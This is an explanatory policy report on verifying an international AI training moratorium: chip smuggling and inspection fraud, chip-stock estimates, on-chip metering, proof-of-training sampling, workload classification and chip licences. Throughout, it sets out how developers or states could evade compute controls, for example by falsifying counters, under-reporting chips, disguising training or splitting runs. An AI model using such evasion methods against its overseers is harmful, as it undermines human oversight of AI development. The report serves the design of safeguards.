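A US criminal case shows how a smuggler might get past an inspection. In 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server builder, and two other men linked to the company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, claiming to be the final user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

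Prosecutors allege that the group staged thousands of non-working replicas so that Super Micro's compliance staff would think the servers were still in the warehouse. The group allegedly reused some of the replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection, which Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before the inspectors came, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

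No court has yet tested these claims, and eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that Super Micro has stressed it is not a defendant. The alleged method was not new. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment.

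The quantities involved are large enough to matter for a moratorium. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the $2.5 billion of servers into roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, although it assumes that as little as half of this reached China. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At the same ratio of computing power to price, those servers would contain about 29,000 H100-equivalents. One smuggling operation could therefore have supplied the whole example cluster in a few weeks.

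BIS eventually noticed and, according to Epoch AI, put a hold on shipments to the South-East Asian company long before the indictment became public. But recovering chips already in another country is much harder than stopping the next shipment.

Inspectors could have caught replicas like these by switching them on. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works, examining labels for tampering and, for stronger proof, asking a powered-on chip for a signed attestation. A replica has no secret key, so it cannot sign one itself. A replica with a network connection might still forward the inspector's challenge to the real server in China and return that server's signature, so the inspector should first disconnect the machine from outside networks.

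### How many chips have leaked

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's computing power. Earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table takes both from Epoch AI's summary.

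| Source | Period | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Total to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, failed shipments and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of traders in China's grey market by the amount each probably sells, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent because both use some of the same cases.

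The share of smuggling that is detected is the hardest number to estimate. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but described these data as "likely unreliable". Experts have underestimated the trade before. CNAS (2023) expected smugglers to move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, but its later central estimate for 2024 was well above that range.

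Other evidence also suggests that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is unusually large. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth only $13.4 million in total, so public shipping records probably capture a very small part of the trade.

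Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China. A registry with current chip locations could show whether any did.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to American companies' computing power. This is reassuring for export controls, which aim to preserve a lead, but less so for a moratorium, because even the low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents is ten times the size of the example cluster.

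Smuggled chips are probably scattered, though. One trader told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, so anyone trying to cheat would have to gather chips from many buyers or link many small sites. A private company would struggle to do this secretly, but a government could order owners to hand over their chips or use them for part of a training run. China's government could also help count these chips if it joined a moratorium, since selling them is legal there. Owners would be more willing to declare their chips if the agreement promised not to confiscate them.

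### Chips that new features would miss

Even perfect security features in new chips would not affect the chips already in use. A firmware update might add location checks to some of them, but only if their owners installed it. Epoch AI estimates a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, so many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 will still be running late in the decade.

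Chips from outside the US supply chain are harder to deal with because American law cannot require their makers to add on-chip controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates a similar share even if Huawei makes 2 million.

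The 4% is equivalent to about 30 of the example clusters in a single year, which matters for a moratorium even though 4% is small for the question both sources discuss, whether China can catch up with the United States. Matching the 29,000 H100s in one cluster would take around 50,000 of Huawei's average chips, or 3.3% of its 2026 production. It would probably take more, because Huawei's software is less mature and half of the chips use slower memory suited to one stage of inference.

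Estimates of Chinese production also vary widely. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that a new US rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China, mostly Nvidia H200s, or about four times what China could make itself this year. Since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, this implies that China could make only about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is more than three times that. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI counts about 430,000 Huawei chips made with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, foreign suppliers' records will be less useful for estimating Huawei's output, and a verifier will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

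A registry based on Huawei's production alone would miss chips from other Chinese makers. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, citing the Financial Times, puts Huawei's share of the Chinese market at 60% this year.

Consumer graphics cards are more numerous than data-center chips, with tens of millions of owners, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its stock estimates. Most are far too slow to matter for large training runs. The exceptions include Nvidia's RTX 5090, which traders advertise on Chinese social media alongside H100s, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

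An RTX 5090 does roughly a fifth as much 16-bit training arithmetic per second as an H100. Replacing 29,000 H100s would take about 140,000 RTX 5090s, which would draw around 80 megawatts, four times as much as the H100s. In practice it would take even more cards, because they have less memory and slower connections to one another. A verifier could reasonably leave ordinary gamers alone and require reports of bulk purchases.

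Exempting small data centres would be riskier. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 AI chips could combine for a large training run, and six such sites would be enough for the example.

### Whether the count can be good enough

The narrow supply chain for AI chips is a reason for optimism. Nvidia alone accounts for roughly half of the installed chips and up to two-thirds of their computing power, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). The chips are also geographically concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A count agreed by those two governments could cover most of the world's stock from the start.

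Sceptics can reply that a cheat needs only a tiny fraction of the chips that remain unaccounted for. A cluster of 29,000 old H100s will still be able to train the same model it can train now, even when older chips are a small share of total computing power. That will happen soon, because the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

New chips from TSMC can be accounted for, as optimists argue, provided that registration begins at the factory. For Chinese production, the main problem is getting inspectors into the plants. If China joined a moratorium, they could count chips and memory there much as they would in Taiwan, but China could not be made to comply through a registry if it stayed out. Existing chips are harder to account for because some owners have lost track of them or have good reason to hide them.

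A verifier could reduce the uncertainty by picking serial numbers at random from Nvidia's production records and trying to find each chip. Smuggled Nvidia chips appear in those records because smugglers divert them after manufacture. If 3% of a random sample of 3,000 were missing, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points either way, or 120,000 H100-equivalents in a stock of 20 million. Epoch AI's range is much wider, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the missing chips would be broken or in a reseller's warehouse, so the first result would overstate the number available to a cheat.

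Such an audit would need legal access to owners in many countries, and it would reveal nothing about Chinese-made chips. The most useful records for those chips would be wafer output, rejected dies and memory deliveries. Physical samples can also help. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which gave investigators foreign suppliers to question.

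Even an error of 120,000 H100-equivalents is four times the example cluster, so the verifier would also have to look for places where missing chips could be working together. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to help. Large sites are difficult to conceal completely. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia without official access to its records.

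## Recording what chips have been used for

A verifier that knows where 29,000 chips are still cannot tell whether they were used to train a banned model over the past hundred days. It also needs records of how much arithmetic the chips did and what it was for. Existing chips measure the amount fairly well, although their makers added the meters to help owners, not inspectors. Recording the purpose is harder, and most methods for doing so exist only as designs.

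### What an H100 already counts

An H100 has built-in performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, considered whether regulators could use them too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the counters they identified. The table's right-hand column shows how each might help a verifier.

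| Counter | What it measures | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | Arithmetic done | Estimating the size of a run |
| Instructions | Commands carried out | Separating matrix arithmetic from other work |
| Memory accesses | Data moving to and from the chip's memory | Telling training from text generation |
| NVLink traffic | Data exchanged with nearby AI chips | Showing which chips worked together |
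| PCIe traffic | Data exchanged with the rest of the server | Spotting links to other groups of chips |
| Power | Electricity used | Checking the other readings |

Whoever operates the machine can read these counters. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* shows programmers how to examine memory and NVLink traffic in detail. Operators also collect readings from many chips at once. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) collected them every minute for four weeks on 52 servers with four H100s each. They calculated power use from each chip's running total of energy used.

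The best evidence on accuracy comes from Nvidia's own engineers. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, used a counter that records the share of clock cycles in which a chip's tensor cores are active. Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply matrices, which is nearly all the arithmetic in training. The engineers combined this share with the chip's clock speed, which rises and falls with heat and power use:

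operations per second ≈ active share × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed) × peak operations per second

For example, if the tensor cores are active half the time and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the chip runs at 40% of its peak, which is the utilisation assumed for the 29,000-chip cluster.

Reading the chips' counters often worked better than relying on the training software's estimates. In one review of Nvidia's internal clusters, only about 20% of the work came with any software estimate of its FLOP, and some of those estimates were badly wrong. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% of peak speed, but the counters showed 26%. The software's formula didn't fit the model's design and overstated its arithmetic about threefold. After the engineers corrected the formula, it gave 18%.

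Across 608 training jobs, the software and counter estimates had a correlation of only 0.53, which rose to 0.78 once the engineers excluded 82 jobs affected by software errors. For jobs on 768 or more chips, the two estimates agreed to within five percentage points on average, which is encouraging because a moratorium mainly concerns large jobs. But nobody in this study was trying to produce false counter readings. The threefold error was accidental, and a developer who wanted to hide a run could just as easily make the software report too little.

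### Making the total trustworthy

A developer could also falsify the counter readings, because they pass through firmware and software on a machine the developer controls. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, since they were designed for debugging.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could collect its readings inside a trusted execution environment and sign them as it would an attestation. Before any measurement began, the verifier would receive the key for checking the chip's signatures.

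A signature is not enough if the owner can choose which readings the chip signs. The tensor-core counter gives an average over at most 30 seconds, so someone has to read it continually and add up the results. An owner could leave out the busiest hours, and the remaining readings would still have genuine signatures. A better meter would keep a running total inside the chip, preserve it when the power goes off, and have no command to reset it. The chip could also number its reports so that a missing one would be noticed.

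The clock speed needs similar treatment because software can read only its current value. In one of Nvidia's tests on an H100, it varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz during a single steady task. Honest sampling averages out this variation, and readings every 30 seconds for 50 minutes gave an error below about 0.2 percentage points. But a dishonest owner could time the readings to catch the clock at its slowest, so the chip itself should do the sampling.

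These additions look modest next to the rest of a modern chip, but they would take years to develop and spread. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

### Why number formats complicate the count

Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to multiply, so an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the tensor-core counter records busy cycles whatever the format, so it doesn't show whether the chip was using 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

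The number format matters a great deal for a fixed limit on operations. If the 29,000 chips in the earlier example ran at 40% of peak for 100 days, the same counter readings could correspond to 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers or 2 × 10^26 with 8-bit numbers. The gap is wider on Nvidia's newer GB200, which can also use 4-bit numbers. In theory, 4-bit operations run four times as fast as 16-bit ones, and the engineers measured a ratio of about 3.4 on large matrices.

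Large training runs also mix number formats. Nvidia's engineers monitored a run on 6,144 GB200s that used 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and at times only 16-bit numbers for debugging. To work out how close the run came to peak speed, they needed the number of operations in each format. A verifier would need the same breakdown, so the chip should keep a separate total for each format. Nvidia's profiling tools can already collect these counts for one job at a time, which suggests that protecting the meter would be harder than building it.

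A moratorium's rules would also have to set how much an 8-bit operation counts toward the limit. Counting every operation equally would be simpler and harder to exploit than counting in proportion to bits, though the proportional rule seems fair. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one but was nearly as useful for training, developers could get almost twice as much training under the limit by switching to 8-bit numbers.

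Chips also do some arithmetic that the model doesn't need. They process matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill any empty space with zeros, which they multiply like other numbers. Nvidia's engineers found that, for large matrices whose dimensions suited the chip, this padding added 2–3% to the number of operations on average and about 9% at most. A limit on all operations performed, including padding, is the easiest to meter, and a developer could stay a few per cent below it to be safe.

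A cheat might try to avoid the tensor cores by multiplying matrices on the H100's general-purpose circuits. With 32-bit numbers, those circuits do only a sixteenth as many operations per cycle as the tensor cores do with 16-bit numbers. The cheat would therefore need up to 16 times as many chips, or about 460,000 in the example, though fewer if the circuits used a faster format. Metering the general-purpose circuits as well would remove the incentive to do this.

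### Adding up totals across chips

Each chip in a training run does its own share of the arithmetic, so a verifier can add the chips' meters without counting anything twice. Double counting becomes a problem when the verifier wants a total for each model, which is what a 10^26 FLOP limit applies to. One way to keep that total is to attach a signed record to the model's weights, as people in the field call its parameters, and update the record as training continues. But every group of chips with a copy of the weights also has a copy of the record, and the verifier must count that history only once:

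new total = old total + the sum of each chip's new work

Suppose a model has already used 10^24 FLOP, and 1,000 chips each do another 10^20. The new total is 1.1 × 10^24. If the verifier added up 1,000 records that each included the model's whole history, it would get about 10^27 and wrongly conclude that the developer had broken the limit.

The training history also has to follow the weights when a developer copies them elsewhere, or anyone could reset the total by renaming the model. If a developer trains two copies separately and then merges them, the new total should include the separate training of both copies but count the training they shared only once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses FLOP counting across several accelerators as a worked example of what a guarantee processor, a secure processor beside the AI chip, could do.

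Verifiers can account for what chips were used for instead of tracking models. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks enough of it to show that too few chip-days remain for a violation. A million registered chips provide 100 million chip-days in 100 days. A 10^26 FLOP training run needs about 2.9 million, so the verifier would have to account for more than 97% of the chip-days to rule one out.

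Both methods depend on knowing which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report only some of them. If the owner of the 29,000-chip cluster declared 20,000 chips, the reported total would be about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, under the limit. To prevent this, chips could confirm one another's identities before exchanging data, and the verifier could then ask for a report from every chip in the group.

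Distributed training makes groups harder to define. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring rules that assume large clusters. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than the ones a 10^26 FLOP limit would cover, but because one training run can span several buildings, a verifier shouldn't treat each building as a separate developer.

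### Shavit's scheme

Complete totals would show how busy the chips were, but not what they were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. A model's weights change gradually during training, so someone with the right records can repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether it produces the same weights.

The scheme has six steps:

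1. At random moments, a chip's firmware takes a weight snapshot, a copy of the weights then in its memory. It calculates a short fingerprint of the snapshot and stores the fingerprint or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The developer keeps a training record, which includes the data in the order the model saw it, the settings and program used, and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
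3. The verifier chooses chips at random from the registry and collects their fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer produces the matching snapshot and the record of the training run it came from.
5. The verifier picks short segments of that record, reruns them from their starting weights, and checks that they end close to the weights in the record.
6. The verifier calculates how much computation the whole record represents and compares it with the limit.

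The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single number in the snapshot. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it prevents the developer from later claiming that the snapshot held different ones. A developer who falsely claims to have done a harmless training run would have to describe one that produces exactly those weights at the right time.

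Full snapshots take up much more space than fingerprints, and owners would have to store them. Saving all 80 gigabytes of memory from each of a million H100s once every ten days would produce about 800,000 terabytes in 100 days. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost $16 million, a small fraction of the price of the chips. The storage needed could be much smaller, because many chips in a training run hold identical weights and the owner needs only one copy.

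Rerunning segments also takes fairly little computation. Suppose a developer declares a permitted run of 10^25 FLOP and divides its record into 10,000 segments. Rerunning 100 of them takes 1% of the original computation, or about 2,900 H100-days, which 290 H100s could do in ten days.

Rerunning a random 1% of the segments is enough to catch a record that is false throughout. If a tenth of the segments were false, 100 random reruns would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if the developer had falsified only one segment, the verifier would have a 1% chance of finding it, and that one segment could be very useful to a cheat. For example, the record might claim that training began from random weights when the developer really began with a copy of a banned model. The verifier should therefore always check the start of the record, along with any segment in which the weights change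 unusually fast.

The verifier also can't require a rerun to reproduce the developer's weights exactly. Chips round numbers after each calculation, so the order in which they add them slightly affects the result, and two honest runs of the same segment may end with slightly different weights. Deciding how much difference to allow is difficult because the limit must be wide enough to accept honest developers' results, but widening it makes forgery easier.

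Nobody has proved that forging a whole record is as hard as it looks. Shavit called secure and efficient protocols for checking these records "an important avenue for future work". In April 2026, Ansari still listed proof of training, along with on-chip metering, as requiring research and development. Ansari's review traces the idea of replaying training segments to earlier work by Jia and colleagues, who called it proof of learning. Their method shows that a developer did the training it claims, but enforcing a moratorium requires knowing that the developer did no other training. Shavit proposed the random fingerprints to address that problem.

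### How many chips to check

A verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip, because a large run leaves fingerprints on many of them. Let *p* be the share of registered chips that took part, and δ the chance of missing all of them that the verifier will accept. Rearranging the formula for random return requests gives the number of checks, *n*:

n = ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 29,000 of 1 million registered chips took part, *p* is 0.029. A 95% chance of finding at least one of them (δ = 0.05) then takes about 102 checks (*n*), and a 99% chance takes 157. These are small numbers for an international inspectorate, even if each check takes several days.

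The formula assumes that every chip in the run logged a fingerprint during the run. Shavit's fuller version allows for chips that did not. If only half of the chips have a useful fingerprint, the effective share falls to 0.0145 and the verifier needs 206 checks.

A developer might try to avoid detection by using each chip only briefly, so that it finishes before the chip takes a snapshot. This doesn't help much, because the same amount of training then needs more chips. Suppose chips take snapshots once every ten days on average, and the developer spreads the run over 290,000 chips for ten days instead of 29,000 for a hundred. About 63% of the chips would log at least one fingerprint, and the verifier would need only 15 checks to catch the run. Training more slowly on fewer chips works better. A year-long run on 7,900 chips would take about 380 checks to catch, and the verifier would have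 to keep sampling for the year.

The most important assumption is that the registry is complete. If all 29,000 chips are missing from it, *p* is zero and no number of checks will find them, so smuggled chips and undeclared Chinese production limit this method too.

The logs must also be accurate, and more sampling does little to help if they aren't. Random gaps in the logs only raise the number of checks needed, as in the example with half the fingerprints missing. But a developer who finds a way to make one chip log harmless weights can probably do the same on all 29,000, and every check would then find a convincing false record.

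Finding a chip from the run also doesn't prove a violation by itself. Each chip in a large run may hold only part of the model, so the verifier has to connect its fingerprint to the rest of the model. A developer who can't explain a fingerprint may have lost the matching file rather than broken the ban. An agreement should specify how long owners must keep records and how many unexplained fingerprints justify a full inspection.

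### Recognising training from its pattern

Rerunning work requires access to weights and data, so it would help if verifiers could first narrow down which jobs to examine. Workload classification is an attempt to identify the kind of work from outside signs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a large training run would stand out because of the number of chips involved, their steady high speed, and the regular way they exchange data.

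Ansari reports that in early tests, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The signs they used included power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the processors were. The data included records from the MIT Supercloud computing cluster, whose users had no reason to disguise their jobs. Ansari found no systematic test of classifiers against deliberate evasion and notes that accuracy falls when a developer splits training among several cloud providers.

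Even if nobody disguised their jobs, 95% accuracy would leave inspectors with a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 10,000 large jobs were banned, and a classifier could correctly identify 95% of banned jobs and 95% of permitted ones. It would flag nine or ten of the banned jobs and about 500 permitted ones, so only about 2% of the flagged jobs would be violations. That would be good enough for choosing which records to examine, but much too weak as proof that a government had broken the rules.

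A developer could change the pattern by adding useless calculations, pausing training at irregular intervals, or running a chatbot on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify programs from outside signs such as power use when the adversary is a state. They think temporary access to the code could make it feasible, because the verifier could run the declared programs and learn their patterns.

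Disguising a training run can take more chips, though, which helps the verifier. If the cheat's chips have to run decoy work half the time, it needs 58,000 chips instead of 29,000 to finish on schedule. In a registry of 1 million, the number of random checks needed to find one of them then falls from 102 to 51. A classifier that cheats can fool may therefore still be useful if fooling it makes them easier to catch by sampling.

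### When inference is part of training

A ban on large training runs depends on verifiers being able to tell training from inference. The distinction is clearest in pre-training, when a model learns to predict existing text. It is much less clear in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and on a chip it looks much like answering customers' questions.

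Generating the text that a model trains on can take more computation than the training itself. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model writes ten attempts of equal length for each one that the developer trains on, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used in training. Inference would then be 77% of the total. A limit of 10^26 FLOP that counted only the computation used to update the weights would allow a run of more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

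One solution is to count all the computation used to produce a model's training data. This works for text that the developer generates for training, provided that the training record includes its source. It is harder to apply to text that first had another use. A company might serve millions of customers for a year and then train a new model on the best of its existing model's answers. The chips were doing ordinary inference when they produced those answers, and no meter could have shown that the answers would later become training data.

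Shavit's scheme also becomes more complicated outside pre-training. A pre-training record can list a fixed set of documents, but in online reinforcement learning the model generates the data during training, using weights that keep changing. The developer would have to save every attempt and its score, and the verifier would need to check that the model could have produced those attempts. Chips that only do inference hold weights that don't change, so fingerprints of those weights show which model the chips were running but not what it was producing or why. Chips doing other scientific work may have no weights to record.

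Data traffic may help distinguish training from inference. Scher and Thiergart consider tight limits on traffic between groups of chips especially promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow connection to the outside. Text is small enough to pass through a slow connection, but the updates that groups must exchange in ordinary training are very large. A group generating 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would need only 3.2 megabits per second to send them.

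Reinforcement learning also requires sending new weights to the chips that generate the attempts. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, which would take 31 hours to send over a connection of 10 megabits per second. At that speed, a developer could not send the full weights every few minutes, but might still manage by compressing the changes or working with older weights. A traffic limit would therefore slow this kind of training without reliably preventing it.

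Developers can also transfer ability from one model to another without a large training run. Ansari describes four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified in compute thresholds. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, teach a small model with a larger one's output, enlarge a model after training it below the limit, or use more computation when the finished model answers questions. Records that trace each model's ancestry could expose the first three. The fourth involves no training, so a moratorium would need a separate rule to restrict it.

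Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but accept that future agreements may need to cover inference and later stages of training. That would make verification considerably more intrusive, because companies use inference to serve their customers and most of it would be legal.

### Keeping secrets from the verifier

Training records contain nearly everything a competitor would want, including the weights, the data and the developer's methods. Governments may have even stronger reasons to protect models they use for defence. Chip owners may also fear that a system for detecting banned runs will be used to monitor everyone else. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could enable government surveillance.

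Some of the checks reveal very little. A fingerprint does not disclose the weights, and a signed meter can report a total without showing what the program did. Sampling also limits disclosure, because most owners would never have to open their records.

The rerun is the difficult part because someone needs the actual weights and data to do it. In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, but Shavit judged these proofs too inefficient for large training runs. He proposed instead a neutral cluster that the developer and verifier both trust. The developer brings the records there, the cluster reruns the chosen segments, and the verifier learns only whether they passed.

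The cluster could be fairly small, since the 290 chips in the earlier example could check a 10^25 FLOP run in ten days. Guards from both sides could watch the cluster, keep it off all outside networks and erase it after each check. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden anything in the chips or software, and a single theft could expose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

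Trusted execution environments could let developers keep their records in-house. The developer would run checking software that both sides had inspected, and the chip would attest to the result. According to Ansari, the H100's confidential-computing feature can protect work on one chip but not a job that spans many, though Nvidia has said it plans broader support in later products. Protecting these larger jobs would partly involve encrypting the traffic between chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the H100 already has circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic, but that its NVLink connections would probably need similar ones.

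*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes running the check on a guarantee processor, which could examine training data and methods without passing them to the verifier. Weights would not have to be sent to a neutral site, but both governments would have to trust the processor instead. They could publish its design so that experts on each side could confirm it was sound, but inspectors would still have to take sample processors apart to check that the factory had followed the design.

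## Licences and limits built into the chip

Good records help a verifier catch a banned training run, but they do not stop it. If inspectors checked a site's logs every three months, a developer with 29,000 H100s could complete 90% of a 10^26 FLOP run between visits. By the time anyone acted on the logs, the developer might have a finished model and several hidden copies. Chips that stop at a limit, or that run only with permission, could prevent the run from finishing.

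Intel's On Demand scheme already locks some features of its processors until the customer buys a licence, as O'Gara and colleagues note, and Representative Bill Foster has proposed licences that would keep smuggled AI chips from working. A moratorium would need a much stronger lock than Intel's, because breaking it could let a government train a model its rivals had agreed not to build, rather than just save a customer some money.

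### How an offline licence works

An offline licence is a small signed file that lets one chip run for a set time or amount of computation. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that chip makers could deliver as a firmware update. Each file contains an allowance in clock cycles, a chip's identity number, and a number for the licence itself. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, so counting cycles is roughly the same as counting hours of use. The process has five steps:

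1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, and the regulator signs a licence for each chip it approves.
2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. It can arrive by any route, including a memory stick, so the chip does not need an internet connection.
3. The chip checks that the regulator's signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
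4. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter falls with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it does no more computation until the owner loads one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, a realistic speed for an H100, it would last about 7.7 days.

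The length of a licence determines how quickly a pause takes effect. If governments agreed to a moratorium and stopped issuing licences, every chip would keep running until its allowance ran out. The 29,000-chip cluster does about 10^24 FLOP a day, so with 7.7-day licences it could do at most 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP before it stopped. With 90-day licences it could do up to 9 × 10^25, which is nearly the whole banned run. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require each chip to attest that it has used its old licences before it gets new ones.

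Short licences may be difficult on existing chips. To prevent an owner from using a licence twice, the chip has to record each licence's number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has some such memory, but Petrie thinks that AI chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit and a chip had 100 spare bits to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days.

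Counting cycles has almost no effect on performance. Owners would have some extra paperwork, and in the simplest version they would lose any unused allowance when a chip lost power. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and that firmware licences could be in use within a year. He expected a more secure hardware version to take two to four years. In September 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues still cited the one-year estimate for the firmware version, and they rated its resistance to tampering as low.

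A licence of this kind would eventually stop a stolen chip, or every chip belonging to an owner who defied the regulator. It would not stop an approved owner from using licensed chips for a banned run, because counting cycles does not distinguish training from inference. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest making renewal depend on evidence of how the owner has used the chips. An owner who could not account for last month's chip-days would then get no licences for next month. This would help only if the regulator could check the usage records before each renewal.

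### Embedded off-switches

A firmware licence depends on a few checks in one part of the chip, so an attacker who defeats them unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip instead. Each block does a minor but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when it has no valid licence.

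Each block handles its own licences. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authoriser, the body that grants permission. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry. A valid signature adds to the block's allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block permits.

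The random number makes old licences useless. The chip also holds no secret for an attacker to steal, because these blocks need only a public key, which nobody can use to sign a licence. A chip that attests its location, by contrast, must hide a private key from its owner.

The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors for a whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the overhead for 10,000 blocks is:

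10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This figure is a share of the transistors. It is only a rough guide to the extra area because it leaves out the wiring that carries licences to each block. Petrie expects that designers could avoid slowing the chip by placing blocks where signals arrive earlier than needed, but confirming this would require a working chip.

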